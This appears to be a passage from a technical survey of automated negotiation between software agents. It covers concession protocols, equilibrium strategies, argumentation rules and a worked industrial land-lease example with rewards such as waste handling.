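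Amgoud and colleagues state stronger results. If some offer is acceptable to both agents at some point in the dialogue, the dialogue ends with such an offer. If it ends without a deal, there was never an offer that both would have been willing to consider. They omit the proofs for lack of space, and another theorem in the same paper is wrong as stated. According to that theorem, an agent has no acceptable offers if all its arguments are about offers and its preferences among them contain no ties or cycles. Each agent in the failed negotiation above meets these conditions, with two arguments and a preference for one of them, yet has an acceptable offer. The results about agreement may still be true, but a designer should check them before relying on them.

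According to the survey, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons proved that, for logic-based negotiation protocols with a message language like FIPA's, deciding whether a given protocol always ends in agreement is intractable.

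## Making concessions in small steps

Kakas and Moraitis's agents concede when they run out of reasons. Dung and colleagues designed a bargaining stage for the house purchase in which each concession instead depends on the other side's last move. Only contractual terms such as price and dates are still open at this stage.

### The rules of the stage

The agents take turns making an offer or accepting the other side's latest one. All offers come from the negotiation set, which is finite, and each agent knows how the other ranks the deals in it. The limits of the set depend on the item, since a buyer will pay more for a better house. The paper's formal condition is reversed for the buyer, so a better house gets a lower maximum price. This error doesn't matter when the parties bargain over a single item.

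An agent concedes if its new offer is strictly better for its opponent than its previous one. Otherwise it stands still. Agents may not go back on an offer, so a new offer is never worse for the opponent than the last. An agent accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as its own last offer.

Three standstills in a row end the negotiation without a deal. Since the agents alternate, an agent that stands still and sees its opponent do the same must concede on its next turn or lose the deal. The two opening offers count as standstills because neither improves on an earlier offer, so the agent that opened must concede at step 3.

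Dung and colleagues call an agent fair if it follows the principle of reciprocity, which means that it concedes or accepts whenever its opponent has made more concessions than it has. Their minimal concession strategy is one way to be fair:

1. Open with your best deal.
2. Concede minimally if the opponent conceded in the previous step, or if this is step 3.
3. Stand still if the opponent stood still in the previous step.

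A minimal concession is the smallest improvement in the opponent's ranking, but it may not be the smallest loss for the agent making it. Suppose an investor has offered a rent of $42 from March. The estate manager would slightly prefer $42 from January, and would like $43 from March better still. The investor has no use for the site before March and would rather pay the extra dollar than start in January. The minimal concession is then $42 from January, even though both sides prefer $43 from March.

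Dung and colleagues assume that rational agents accept only Pareto-optimal deals, but their negotiation set also contains deals that are not Pareto-optimal. A programmer should delete those first. The two agents rank the remaining deals in opposite orders, so the smallest gain for one is also the smallest loss for the other.

### A rent between 42 and 45

Suppose the estate manager will lease a site for $42 per square metre or more, the investor will pay up to $45, and rents are in whole dollars. The negotiation set is 42, 43, 44 and 45. If both agents use the minimal concession strategy, the result depends on which agent opens the negotiation.

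| Step | Investor opens | Manager opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | investor offers 42 | manager offers 45 |
| 2 | manager offers 45 | investor offers 42 |
| 3 | investor offers 43 | manager offers 44 |
| 4 | manager offers 44 | investor offers 43 |
| 5 | investor offers 44 | manager offers 43 |
| 6 | manager accepts 44 | investor accepts 43 |

In both cases the opener does a dollar worse. The opening offers are three steps apart and the opener moves first, so it concedes two of the three steps. If the investor could pay 46, the gap would be four steps, each side would concede two, and the rent would be 44 whoever opened. Opening is therefore a disadvantage only when the number of possible deals is even. The opener loses at most one step, so an agent that has to open should ask for finer steps. In steps of 50 cents, the same range has seven possible rents, and the rent is 43.50 whoever opens.

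A different protocol gives the same result. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who take turns to offer deals from a finite list, may not repeat an offer, and must take the last remaining deal if they have rejected all the others. With an even number of deals, the opener can reject one offer fewer than the other party. If the investor opens and there are four possible rents, it can reject only one, so it can rule out 45, while the manager can rule out 42 and 43, which leaves 44. The equilibrium strategies also produce the same first four offers as in the table, which are 42, 45, 43 and 44.

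Under this strategy, each party concedes one step at a time, but the steps need not be equal in value. Suppose the list of permitted rents is 42, 43, 44, 44.50, 44.75 and 45. The investor still opens with 42 and moves up a dollar at a time, while the manager comes down 25 cents at a time, and they meet at 44.50. A party that helps write the list can therefore gain by adding closely spaced deals near its own best outcome.

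### Why the strategy is stable

Dung and colleagues prove that every negotiation under these rules ends, and say this follows immediately from the negotiation set being finite. The proof also needs two of the other rules. Without the ban on going back, an agent could alternate between two offers forever, and without the failure rule, both agents could repeat their offers forever. With both rules, each agent can concede at most three times over the four rents, with at most two standstills between one concession and the next.

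If both agents use the minimal concession strategy, they always reach a deal. By the main theorem, they are then also in a symmetric Nash equilibrium, one in which both parties use the same strategy. In the proof sketch, one agent departs from the strategy while its opponent keeps to it. If the talks fail, the departing agent is worse off than with a deal. If they succeed, the agent can never have stood still, because its opponent would have stood still in reply and the talks would have failed. It must therefore have departed by making some concessions larger than necessary, which cannot improve its result.

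The step about standing still is wrong. A footnote in the same paper explains that an agent can stand still once, see its opponent do the same, and then concede to keep the talks alive. In the rent example, the investor could do this at step 5:

- Step 5: the investor repeats 43.
- Step 6: the manager repeats 44.
- Step 7: the investor offers 44, since a third standstill would end the talks.
- Step 8: the manager accepts 44.

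The investor ended up paying the same rent two steps later, because the manager's agent answered the pause with its own. The same two offers then stood and it was the investor's turn again, but the investor could no longer pause.

Pausing at other points, or mixing pauses with larger concessions, doesn't help the investor either. Let *k* be the number of steps between the opening offers, here 3, and suppose that the investor opens and the manager uses the strategy. The manager concedes only in reply to a concession, so before it makes its *m*-th concession, the investor has made at least *m* and the manager has made *m* − 1. The two offers cannot have met yet, or the manager would have accepted, so *m* + (*m* − 1) must be less than *k*. With *k* = 3, the manager can concede only once, so it never asks for less than 44. It also never accepts less than its own last offer, so the investor cannot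 bring the rent below 44.

If the manager opens, its concession at step 3 is not a reply to anything, and the condition becomes 2(*m* − 1) < *k*. The manager can then concede twice, and the lowest rent is 43. Both limits equal the rents in the table, so the theorem holds, at least after the dominated deals are removed, although the published sketch does not prove it.

The theorem does not rule out other stable outcomes. Suppose the investor's agent never offers more than 42, and the manager's agent, knowing this, drops to 42 at its first opportunity. Neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. The investor's agent isn't fair in the sense defined above, but the failure rule doesn't require agents to be fair. The minimal concession strategy is a good choice against an opponent that also uses it, so a designer needs some reason to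 expect that the opponent will.

### What the theorem assumes

The strongest assumption is that each agent knows the other's preferences and reservation value. An agent that does not know them cannot work out the negotiation set or find the smallest step in its opponent's ranking. If both agents know them, they can calculate the final rent before making any offers, so the offers only carry out a result that is already fixed.

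Dung and colleagues also assume that agents are honest and open with each other. The protocol can enforce part of this through the ban on going back, but it cannot make agents reveal their true reservation values. A manager that falsely gave 44 as its minimum would change the whole range.

The model has no penalty for delay, although the stated reason for its failure rule is that agents have limited time. If each exchange of offers took a week, the investor would do better to depart from the strategy at step 3 and offer 44 at once. The manager would come down to 44 at step 4, and the investor would accept at step 5, one step earlier and at the same rent. Opening with 44 would be a mistake, however, because the manager would answer with 45 and the investor would then have to concede at step 3, when the only concession left is 45. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, where delay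 hurts both sides, two equally patient parties reach a deal that slightly favours the opener.

Finally, both agents regard failure as worse than any deal in the set, which holds if their reservation values are right. A manager with a second tenant willing to pay 44 should have a reservation value of 44. If the manager learned of that tenant halfway through the talks, it would need to recalculate the set, which the model does not allow for.

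The approach can still be useful against people despite these assumptions. Hazon and colleagues had 150 participants bargain under their alternating protocol, and each side knew the other's ranking. The participants often departed from the equilibrium strategies but tended to reach the equilibrium deals. An agent that followed the equilibrium did significantly better than the human negotiators. This surprised the researchers because earlier agents of this kind had often done badly with people.

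### Conceding at the same time

The strategy adapts the older monotonic concession protocol. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) introduced it for two postmen who can swap letters to shorten their routes. In every round, both agents make an offer simultaneously. They agree as soon as one agent finds the other's offer at least as good as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail immediately, and each postman delivers his own letters.

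An agent here decides whether to concede by comparing how much each side has to lose. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a measure for this:

risk = (utility lost by accepting the other's offer) ÷ (utility lost if the talks fail)

An agent with a high risk value would lose almost as much by accepting the other agent's offer as by failing to reach a deal, so it has little to lose by holding out. The agent with the lower risk value concedes, or both do if the values are equal, and each concession is just large enough to make the other agent concede next. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) explains that this leads to the deal with the highest product of the two utilities because the agent with the lower risk value is always the one whose current offer has the lower product.

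In the rent example, the investor's utility is the number of dollars saved below 45, and the manager's is the number gained above 42. The investor starts by offering 42 and the manager 45. Each side would lose all its utility by accepting the other's offer, so both risk values are 1 and both concede, the investor to 43 and the manager to 44. Each would now lose one unit out of two by accepting, so both risk values are 1/2 and both should concede again. The investor would then offer 44 and the manager 43. Each offer satisfies the other side, and the product of the two utilities is 2 at either rent, so a coin toss decides between them.

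An agent that expects this can do better by holding firm in the last round:

| | Manager concedes | Manager holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Investor concedes | coin toss between 43 and 44 | 44 |
| Investor holds firm | 43 | no lease |

If the manager is going to concede, the investor should hold firm and get 43 for certain. The manager can reason in the same way, and if both hold firm there is no lease. Zeuthen's strategy is therefore not in equilibrium. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make it stable by having the agents choose at random in the last round, with probabilities that leave the other side no better option. With the utilities above, each agent should concede with probability 2/3, so in one negotiation out of nine both hold firm and get nothing, even though they could have signed a lease.

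Dung and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agents take turns. The second agent sees whether the first has conceded before it decides, so they never have to guess at the same time. The order of moves replaces the coin toss, which is why the opener is at a disadvantage. Dung and colleagues' strategy also needs only rankings, whereas Zeuthen's needs utilities. But utilities have the advantage of not depending on how closely the deals on the list are spaced. With the uneven list of rents from earlier, the product of the agents' utilities is highest at 43 and 44, while minimal concessions lead to 44.50.

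If the parties know each other's utilities, they can use a much simpler protocol. In the version Endriss describes, each agent proposes one deal, and the deal with the higher product of utilities wins, with a coin toss for ties. An agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes most among those with the highest product. For the lease, the investor would propose 43 and the manager 44, and a coin toss would decide between them. This protocol is both stable and efficient, but Endriss still studies gradual concessions because they resemble the way people negotiate.

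### Conceding without knowing the other side

Morge and Mancarella (2010), in *Assumption-Based Argumentation for the Minimal Concession Strategy*, thought it too strong to assume that agents know each other's preferences in ARGUGRID's industrial cases, such as the purchase of satellite images. Their agents therefore measure concessions by their own rankings. To concede, an agent gives up its latest offer and proposes the deal it ranks next among those the other side has not rejected. Answering an offer with a different one counts as rejecting it.

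Their example has four image services. The buyer wants fast delivery above all, then a low price and high resolution. The seller wants a high price above all, then slow delivery and low resolution, and neither will give up its main goal.

| Service | Price | Resolution | Delivery | Acceptable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | low | slow | seller |
| b | high | high | slow | seller |
| c | high | low | fast | both |
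| d | low | low | fast | buyer |

The seller opens with a and the buyer answers with d. The seller is indifferent between b and c and happens to offer b next. The buyer rejects b because delivery is slow, and concedes by offering c, which the seller accepts. If the agents had known each other's limits, the negotiation set would have contained only c, leaving nothing to bargain over. Offering b was a poor concession because it gave up as much as offering c without helping the buyer, but the seller could not have known that.

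Arguments enter because each agent treats its next move as a decision to argue about, in the same way as it argues about which service to buy. The possible moves, such as conceding and standing still, are assumptions that exclude each other. In simplified form, three of the rules are:

```
optimal  if concede(x) and they_conceded
            and not_rejected(x) and not_their_offer(x)
optimal  if stand_still and they_stood_still
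            and under_three_standstills
optimal  if concede(x) and they_stood_still
            and three_standstills
            and not_rejected(x) and not_their_offer(x)
```

When the buyer chooses its second offer, the seller has just conceded, so the first rule applies. The seller has implicitly rejected d and has offered a and b. These facts defeat the assumptions the rule needs for those three services, which leaves c. The choice also fits the buyer's goals, because c is fast. As in Morge's earlier demonstration, the agents send each other only offers, and Morge and Mancarella leave the exchange of reasons to future work.

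Under the third rule, three standstills no longer end the talks. Instead, the agent whose turn it is concedes further or accepts. Two agents that follow these rules will therefore find a deal whenever one exists, even if neither knows the other's limits. Morge and Mancarella also claim that the deal is Pareto-optimal.

They acknowledge that the strategy is no longer in equilibrium, and the rent example suggests why. The offers run 42, 45, 43 and 44 as before. The investor then repeats 43, the manager repeats 44, and the investor repeats 43 again. Under the rules of Dung and colleagues, the talks would end there, but here the manager's agent accepts 43, so the investor saves a dollar by waiting.

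When agents measure concessions by their own rankings, a new offer can also be worse for the other agent than an earlier one. Morge, Mathieu and Mancarella show this in *Assumption-based argumentation for the minimal concession strategy of agents* with two agents that swap resources. Agent 1 holds r1 and r2 and wants as many resources as possible. Agent 2 holds r3 and wants r2 most. At move 5, agent 1 offers to swap r2 for r3. Agent 2 asks for r2 outright, and agent 1 then offers r1 for r3, which is no worse for agent 1 but worse for agent 2. The rules therefore let an agent accept any earlier offer, not just the latest. Agent 2 closes the deal at move 8 by accepting the earlier swap of r2 for r3.

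### Matching the other side's concessions

A more recent strategy, Dave de Jonge's MiCRO (2022), also needs no knowledge of the opponent but is strictly reciprocal. It lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself. It proposes the next deal on the list only if it has made no more distinct proposals than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats an earlier one. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst deal it would currently propose, and never goes below its reservation value.

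Over the four rents, two MiCRO agents make the same offers as in the first table and agree on 44 one step sooner. With a longer list of rents, they may miss a deal. Suppose rents from 35 to 60 are possible and neither side knows the other's limits. The investor opens with 35 and the manager with 60. When the investor reaches 45, its limit, the manager has come down only to 50. The manager moves once more, to 49, and then both repeat their offers until time runs out, although any rent from 42 to 45 would have suited both. Morge and Mancarella's agents would have reached 45, because the manager would have conceded after each round of standstills. Strict matching protects an agent from being worn down, as the manager was in the last example, but it can miss deals that an agent willing to concede after standstills would reach.

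*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends the strategy to three parties, where it is less clear whose concessions an agent should match. If two agents match whichever party has conceded most, they can keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party waits for its best deal. In the extended strategy, an agent therefore matches the party that has conceded least. Accepting another party's offer also counts as a concession, since otherwise two agents can wait for new offers from a third that keeps accepting an old one.

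They tested this version against winners of an annual competition for negotiating programs, in ten scenarios such as buying a car or planning a holiday. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average results were:

| Agent | Mean utility | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent | 80.46 | 98.33% |
| PonPoko | 79.59 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 | 75.84 | 99.00% |

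Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues note that MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent may be due to chance. The lead is notable mainly because the other three strategies try to model their opponents and MiCRO does not. Three MiCRO agents averaged 83.69 each, and an agent that switched to any of the other strategies would have got at most 75.91, so the group forms an equilibrium among the four strategies tested. Three PonPoko agents, averaging 74.60 each, also form an equilibrium. Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, a second MiCRO scored 63.13, which is less than any of the other three strategies would have scored. As with the investor that never offers more than 42, the best way to concede depends on which strategy the other side is expected to use.

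## The land lease for a computer assembly plant

In the house purchase, Dung and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the seller cares about the price and the completion date but not about who moves in. They planned to remove this assumption. The assumption fits an industrial estate badly, because the estate's manager may have to supply a factory with water and put up with its waste for decades. The manager therefore has to choose a tenant while the investor chooses a site.

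Phan Minh Dung, Phan Minh Thang and Nguyen Duy Hung worked through a case in which an investor wants to lease land for a computer assembly plant. They presented it in Dresden on 29 September 2008, according to the programme of CLIMA (2008), a workshop on logic for systems of several agents, and published it in 2009. As in the house purchase, the investor's agent first looks for suitable locations, using structural goals such as transport. The estate manager's agent now also looks for suitable tenants, using structural goals such as conserving resources. The two agents then bargain over contractual goals, such as the cost of waste disposal, under a new protocol based on arguments, whereas in the house purchase arguments supported only the choice of house.

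Toni reports that an extension of the house-buying method also introduced rewards, which are extra benefits that one side offers to make a deal acceptable. Waste disposal works well as a reward because an estate can often handle it for less than each tenant would pay alone.

The lease case belongs to the least tested part of the ARGUGRID project. *E-Business in ArguGRID* (Toni, 2007) describes three scenarios: procurement, satellite images, and planning a business in a new country, including choosing a location. Companies supplied the first two from their own experience. Academics at the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand, where Dung and Thang worked, developed the third after extensive market and field analysis, but they were not practitioners. The project's leaflet lists all three as test cases but calls the third "a vision", and Toni and colleagues mention tests only of the other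 two. The lease therefore models how agents could negotiate, without evidence that they have done so in practice.

The sites, tenants and prices below are illustrations of the method and do not come from Dung, Thang and Hung.

### Two sites and an unfinished road

Suppose the investor ranks port access 3, skilled labour 2 and flood safety 2. Site A has skilled labour and is safe from floods, but it will have port access only if the government finishes a road. Site B is next to the port and has skilled labour, but it floods. The investor's agent can represent this with eight rules:

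```
port          if site_a and road_built
labour        if site_a
flood_safe    if site_a
port          if site_b
labour        if site_b
road_built    if expect_road
road_missing  if expect_no_road
road_built    if funding_signed and no_delay
```

There are five assumptions, each with a contrary.

| Assumption | Contrary |
|---|---|
| `site_a` | `site_b` |
| `site_b` | `site_a` |
| `expect_road` | `road_missing` |
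| `expect_no_road` | `road_built` |
| `no_delay` | `delay_reported` |

The framework separates the expectation of a road from the conclusion that a road will be built. If `road_built` were itself an assumption in a flat framework, the agent could not derive it from evidence such as a signed funding agreement.

At first the agent has no facts about the road. Two preferred extensions contain `site_a`. One includes `expect_road` and yields all three goals, while the other includes `expect_no_road` and yields only labour and flood safety. Two preferred extensions also contain `site_b`, and both yield port access and labour, since the road makes no difference there. The agent compares the goals that hold in every case:

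| What the investor knows | Certain at site A | Certain at site B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing definite about the road | labour, flood safety | port, labour | B |
| the government has signed the funding | port, labour, flood safety | port, labour | A |
| the funding is signed, but work is running late | labour, flood safety | port, labour | B |

In the first row, port access decides the matter because it outranks flood safety.

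Site A's manager now sends proof that the government has signed the funding for the road. The investor's agent adds `funding_signed` as a fact and, together with `no_delay`, derives `road_built`. This is the contrary of `expect_no_road`, and nothing in the framework yields `delay_reported`, so `expect_no_road` has no defence. Only one preferred extension with `site_a` is left, and it yields all three goals. Site A now meets every goal that site B meets and is also safe from floods, so the agent prefers it.

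The rule about funding needs the assumption `no_delay`, as the last row shows, because governments can sign for a road and still build it late. If the investor reads about a delay, its agent adds `delay_reported`, can no longer derive `road_built` from the funding, and returns to site B. A designer should also define `road_built` to mean that the road will open before the factory does.

The agent keeps choosing B even when the road is 95% likely, whereas an agent that used the ranks as utilities would switch to A once the chance of a road exceeded one third. This caution hurts the investor less than it hurt the house buyer who was worried about an airport, because the manager has a reason to find proof that the road will be built. The agent can also tell the manager that it needs this proof, because a dispute over port access at site A stops at the assumption `expect_no_road`.

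### Screening the tenants

Choosing tenants is an ordinary part of running an industrial estate. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) listed "admission policies" next to sales and lease policies on the agenda of a meeting about such estates.

Suppose site A's manager ranks low water use 3, local jobs 2 and clean air 2, and has two applicants for the plot. The computer assembler would bring jobs and keep the air clean, but would use little water only if it does not wash its circuit boards after soldering. The other applicant, a warehouse, would use little water and keep the air clean but would employ hardly anyone. The manager's rules have the same form as the investor's:

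```
low_water   if assembler and no_washing
jobs        if assembler
clean_air   if assembler
low_water   if warehouse
clean_air   if warehouse
```

Here `assembler` and `warehouse` are assumptions and each other's contraries. So are `no_washing` and `washing`, because the manager does not know how the factory will work. Leasing to the assembler is certain to bring jobs and clean air, while leasing to the warehouse is certain to bring low water use and clean air. Low water use ranks highest, so the manager favours the warehouse.

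The assembler can remove this doubt itself by accepting a lease clause that forbids washing boards on the site. The designer then treats `no_washing` as an assumption, like the flat cost in the ordering-system purchase, and its contrary is that the tenant refuses the clause. With the clause, the assembler meets all three goals and the manager prefers the assembler to the warehouse. Site A's manager could not have removed the doubt about the road this way, because the government is building the road and the manager can only pass on evidence.

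With both sides choosing, talks over site A begin only if the investor favours the site and the manager favours the investor.

| Road funding | Washing | Investor favours | Site A's manager favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| unproven | unresolved | site B | the warehouse |
| proven | unresolved | site A | the warehouse |
| unproven | ruled out | site B | the assembler |
| proven | ruled out | site A | the assembler |

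In the first row, the manager may already have the funding agreement, and the investor may have no plans to wash boards. But the manager prefers the warehouse and so has little reason to send documents to the investor, while the investor prefers site B and has little reason to promise the manager anything. The investor leases site B, and the warehouse takes site A. Economists who study such markets would call these pairs unstable, because the manager and the investor would have preferred to deal with each other if each had known what the other knew.

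The house purchase cannot go wrong in this way because its seller has no preference between buyers. To avoid the problem here, each agent could tell its second choice why it was ruled out and ask for evidence before making a final decision. The investor can avoid committing itself early by making its offer conditional, as the agents of Kakas and Moraitis do, and promising not to wash boards if the funding for the road is signed.

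A manager with structural goals can also set a different minimum rent for each tenant, whereas the seller's minimum in the house purchase depends on the house, whoever buys it. For example, the manager of site A might want at least $44 per square metre from an assembler that does not wash its boards and $47 from one that does. The screening then affects the bargaining over rent as well as the decision whether to bargain.

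### A gap of one dollar

Suppose both agents have settled their doubts and now discuss the rent for site A. The investor can spend at most $45 per square metre on rent and waste disposal together. A contractor would charge $2 for disposal, so the investor can pay at most $43 in rent. The manager needs at least $44, so the negotiation set is empty.

However, the estate has a waste plant with spare capacity, and handling the factory's waste there would cost the manager only $0.50 per square metre. Including this service in the lease changes both limits.

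| | Without waste handling | With waste handling |
|---|---|---|
| Most the investor would pay | $43 | $45 |
| Least the manager would accept | $44 | $44.50 |
| Possible rents | none | $44.50 to $45 |

At $44.75, for example, each side is 25 cents better off than at its limit.

The same calculation works for any reward. Let *b* be the most the investor would pay without it and *s* the least the manager would accept. If the reward is worth *v* to the investor and costs the manager *c*, the rent has to lie between *s* + *c* and *b* + *v*. Such a rent exists when

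*v* − *c* ≥ *s* − *b*

In the example, the reward is worth $2 to the investor and costs the manager $0.50, and the difference of $1.50 covers the $1 gap. A reward worth only $1.20 to the investor would leave the parties 30 cents apart, even though it would still be worth more than it cost. A cash rebate can never close a gap, because it costs the manager as much as it gives the investor. The manager has to offer something it can provide for less than the investor would pay elsewhere.

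For the same reason, agents should not wait until talks fail to offer rewards. Suppose the parties' rent limits had overlapped and they were about to agree on a lease without waste handling. Adding the handling and raising the rent by $1 would make the investor $1 better off and the manager 50 cents better off, so the lease without handling would not be Pareto-optimal.

The manager can propose this only if it knows that waste disposal matters to the investor. If the investor rejects a rent of $44 without giving a reason, the manager sees only a tenant that will not pay enough. If the investor explains that it has to pay a contractor $2 for waste disposal, the manager can compare that figure with its own cost and see that a deal is possible.

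Once the parties have a range, they can use the minimal concession strategy from the last section to agree on an amount within it. With concessions of 25 cents, they reach $44.75 whoever makes the first offer.

### Why the reward is an argument

Toni writes that rewards "can be seen as arguments in favour of agreement". The logic of assumptions makes this more precise. Suppose the manager asks for $44.75, and the investor's agent judges the offer by these rules:

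```
too_expensive  if rent_above_43 and no_compensation
compensation   if waste_handled and rent_at_most_45
waste_handled  if handling_promised and promise_kept
```

The agent treats `accept`, `no_compensation` and `promise_kept` as assumptions. Their contraries are `too_expensive`, `compensation` and `broke_earlier_promise`. The two statements about the rent are facts.

Without a promise, `no_compensation` yields `too_expensive`, which defeats `accept`. The agent cannot counter this objection, so it turns the offer down. When the manager promises to handle the waste, the agent adds `handling_promised` as a fact. It can now derive `compensation` from the assumption `promise_kept`, which defeats `no_compensation`, so `accept` belongs to the only preferred extension. The promise restores a conclusion the agent had rejected, just as news of a flood restored the conclusion that the late supplier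 would deliver on time.

A reward differs from the flood because the manager creates the reason by making the promise and has to pay for it later. A flood happened whether or not anyone mentions it, and a buyer can check the report. The investor cannot yet check whether the manager will keep the promise, but it can look at the manager's record. If the manager broke such a promise to an earlier tenant, the agent adds `broke_earlier_promise`, loses `compensation` and rejects the rent again.

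A lease at $44.75 with waste handling is a different deal from one without it. If the two agents had listed every possible service in advance, their negotiation set would already contain both deals, and they would need no special move for rewards. But an estate could offer a tenant hundreds of services, and most would not help. A shuttle bus for the staff, for example, gives the investor no reason to withdraw its objection about waste costs. An argument connects a reward to a particular objection, which helps the manager find a suitable one. It also gives the investor something specific to challenge. For example, the investor could reply that the waste plant cannot treat solvents, and the agents would then discuss the plant without starting again on the rent.

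The manager can sometimes offer information instead of a reward, at no cost to itself. Suppose a contractor near the estate would take the waste for $0.80, and the investor did not know this. Once the manager tells it, the investor can pay a rent of up to $44.20, so a lease is possible without any promise. The two sides then have only 20 cents to share, compared with 50 cents if the estate handles the waste, because the estate can do it more cheaply than the contractor. Offering the service is still the manager's best move, but an investor that knows about the cheaper contractor has a better alternative if the manager asks for too much.

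### One site at a time

Dividing the process into two phases keeps each decision small, but it can lead the investor to the wrong site. The agent considers only its structural goals when choosing a site, so a low rent cannot make up for an unmet goal. If the road remains in doubt, the investor starts talks over site B even if site A costs half as much.

If no deal is possible at site B, the agent should go back to its second choice. A more thorough agent would negotiate over both sites and compare the two contracts. This takes twice as many negotiations, and the principal then has to say how much rent port access is worth, which ranked goals were meant to make unnecessary.

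Waste disposal involves both kinds of goal. Whether an estate has a waste plant is a fixed property, but the price of using the plant is negotiable. If the investor treated waste disposal only as a contractual matter, it might reject an estate with an excellent plant before learning about it. The investor's agent could avoid this by asking each estate about its services during the first phase and recording the answers for later.

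### What a real lease would still need

Dung, Thang and Hung cite the website of Amata Vietnam, which runs industrial estates. Land leases in Vietnam illustrate how much a contract of this kind has to settle. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that a tenant typically leases vacant land from the state for up to 50 or 70 years and develops it. In industrial zones, companies commonly sublease their land.

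Over such a period, the waste clause could make a good lease bad for the manager. At a rent of $44.75, the manager earns 75 cents more than its minimum and spends 50 cents handling the waste. If wages or environmental rules push that cost above 75 cents, the manager would be better off without the lease. Doubling the factory's output might do the same by raising the cost to about $1. The lease therefore needs a limit on the amount of waste and a rule for adjusting the price. The example has neither, because its agents compare the value of each term only once, at signing.

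Payment is another open term. According to Baker McKenzie, a tenant that leases from the state can pay the rent every year or in a lump sum, but can mortgage its land-use rights only if it has paid for the whole term. A factory owner that needs a bank loan may therefore strongly prefer to pay a lump sum. The Investor's *Issues foreign investors should know when leasing industrial land in Vietnam* advises tenants to find out how the estate's developer pays for its own lease, because a tenant's rights to transfer or sublease the land depend on the form of lease. The developer's payment arrangement is already fixed for a given estate, so the investor's agent should check it while choosing a site. The parties also bargain over the right to sell or sublet, since many contracts require the developer's approval and some add a fee.

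Nguyen, in *The Nature of Contract for Subleasing Land in Industrial Parks in Vietnam*, explains that a tenant will push for a sublease that resembles a purchase, with as much flexibility as possible, while the developer typically wants restrictions and continuing obligations so that it keeps control of the park's standards. A clause against washing circuit boards is one such restriction. An agent that treats it only as a way to win the manager's approval would overlook that an investor may want to change its production methods in twenty years, or to sell the factory to someone who washes boards.

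Some conditions depend on people outside the negotiation. eRegulations' *List of steps* for investors in Ho Chi Minh City lists approval of an environmental impact report, a planning certificate and an official decision on the land lease before the signing of the lease contract. Neither agent can promise these approvals. Like the government's road, each is an assumption that a third party may defeat, so the parties should agree in advance on what happens if an authority refuses. They might make the lease conditional on the approvals or divide the costs already incurred. If they negotiate the rent without settling this question, whichever side pays first bears a large risk.

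The agents' final agreement also has to become a legal document. In Vietnam, the parties must put a lease of land-use rights in writing and register it with the Land Registry (Tran and Duong, 2026, in *Real Estate 2026*). A person would still have to make sure that a record such as "rent 44.75, waste handled" becomes clauses covering which waste is handled, how often, and who pays if the plant breaks down.

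A tenant may also break a promise it has signed, and the logic has to allow for that. Tran and Duong say that when a tenant breaks a lease and the lease ends, the landlord can claim its actual losses, interest on late payments and a penalty of 8% of the obligation breached. The penalty is easy to calculate for unpaid rent, but the promise not to wash boards has no price. Unless the lease puts a value on that promise, the manager might have to prove what the extra water cost. Evicting a tenant usually requires a court case, which may take two to six years. A manager that picks the assembler over the warehouse because of the assembler's promise about water should plan for that delay, for instance by asking for a deposit or a higher rent for each month in which the factory uses more than an agreed amount of water.

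## Measured effects of arguing on deals

Researchers have mostly used simulations to study whether reasons and rewards, like those in the lease example, improve deals. They write agents that argue and similar agents that only make offers, let both negotiate many times, and compare the results. Arguing could increase the joint value of deals, meaning their total worth to both sides, or merely give the better arguer a larger share.

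### Reasons for refusing

Hussain and Toni (2008), in *On the benefits of argumentation for negotiation*, tested agents that reason with ABA. Two agents each lack resources and ask the other for them, as in the picture and mirror example. Hussain and Toni call agents effective if they find a reallocation of the resources when one exists and fail when none does. Agents that gave reasons for their refusals were more effective. Failing correctly is useful too, because an agent that knows no deal is possible can turn to someone else instead of making more offers.

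Först, Rettinger and Nickles, in *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation*, compared the quality of deals in a production game. Each player receives random resources, stores them in a queue and must feed those at the front into a machine. The machine holds one type of resource at a time. A full load earns a point, but adding a resource of another type spoils the load. Players cannot see each other's queues, but they can agree to exchange resources in each round, so a resource that one player does not need may complete the other's load.

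Both types of agent propose deals in order, starting with the best for themselves, and accept an offer only when they have nothing better left to propose. The arguing agents also explain what is wrong with the proposals they receive, which lets the other side rule out more deals. The two types are otherwise the same, so any difference in results comes from the arguments. As an upper benchmark, Först and colleagues added a trusted mediator that knows both players' resources and preferences and picks the deal with the highest product of the two players' gains.

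The mediator produced the best deals, followed by the arguing agents and then the agents limited to proposals. The arguing agents also agreed faster than those limited to proposals. Firms would rarely show a mediator their private information, but arguing let the agents recover some of the value lost by not using one, without full disclosure.

### Promises about the next deal

A promise about a later deal can also make an offer acceptable. In an example from *Negotiating using rewards* (Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues, 2007), a buyer wants a red car but offers too little for it. The seller promises her at least 10% off her yearly service if she takes a blue car at the asking price. The deal saves her money later and clears some of his stock.

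In an experiment by Ramchurn and colleagues, two agents negotiate twice in a row over four issues, such as price and time of payment. The second negotiation takes place only if the first succeeds. Each agent cares more than the other about two of the issues, and neither knows the other's utilities. An agent can promise to accept limits on the second deal if the other side gives way on the first, or it can give way itself and ask for such a promise. They ran the experiment 15 times with groups of 80 agents.

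| Agents | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Joint utility per agreement | Joint utility per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics, offers only | 547 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Standard tactics with rewards added | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| New tactic designed around rewards | 26 | 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |

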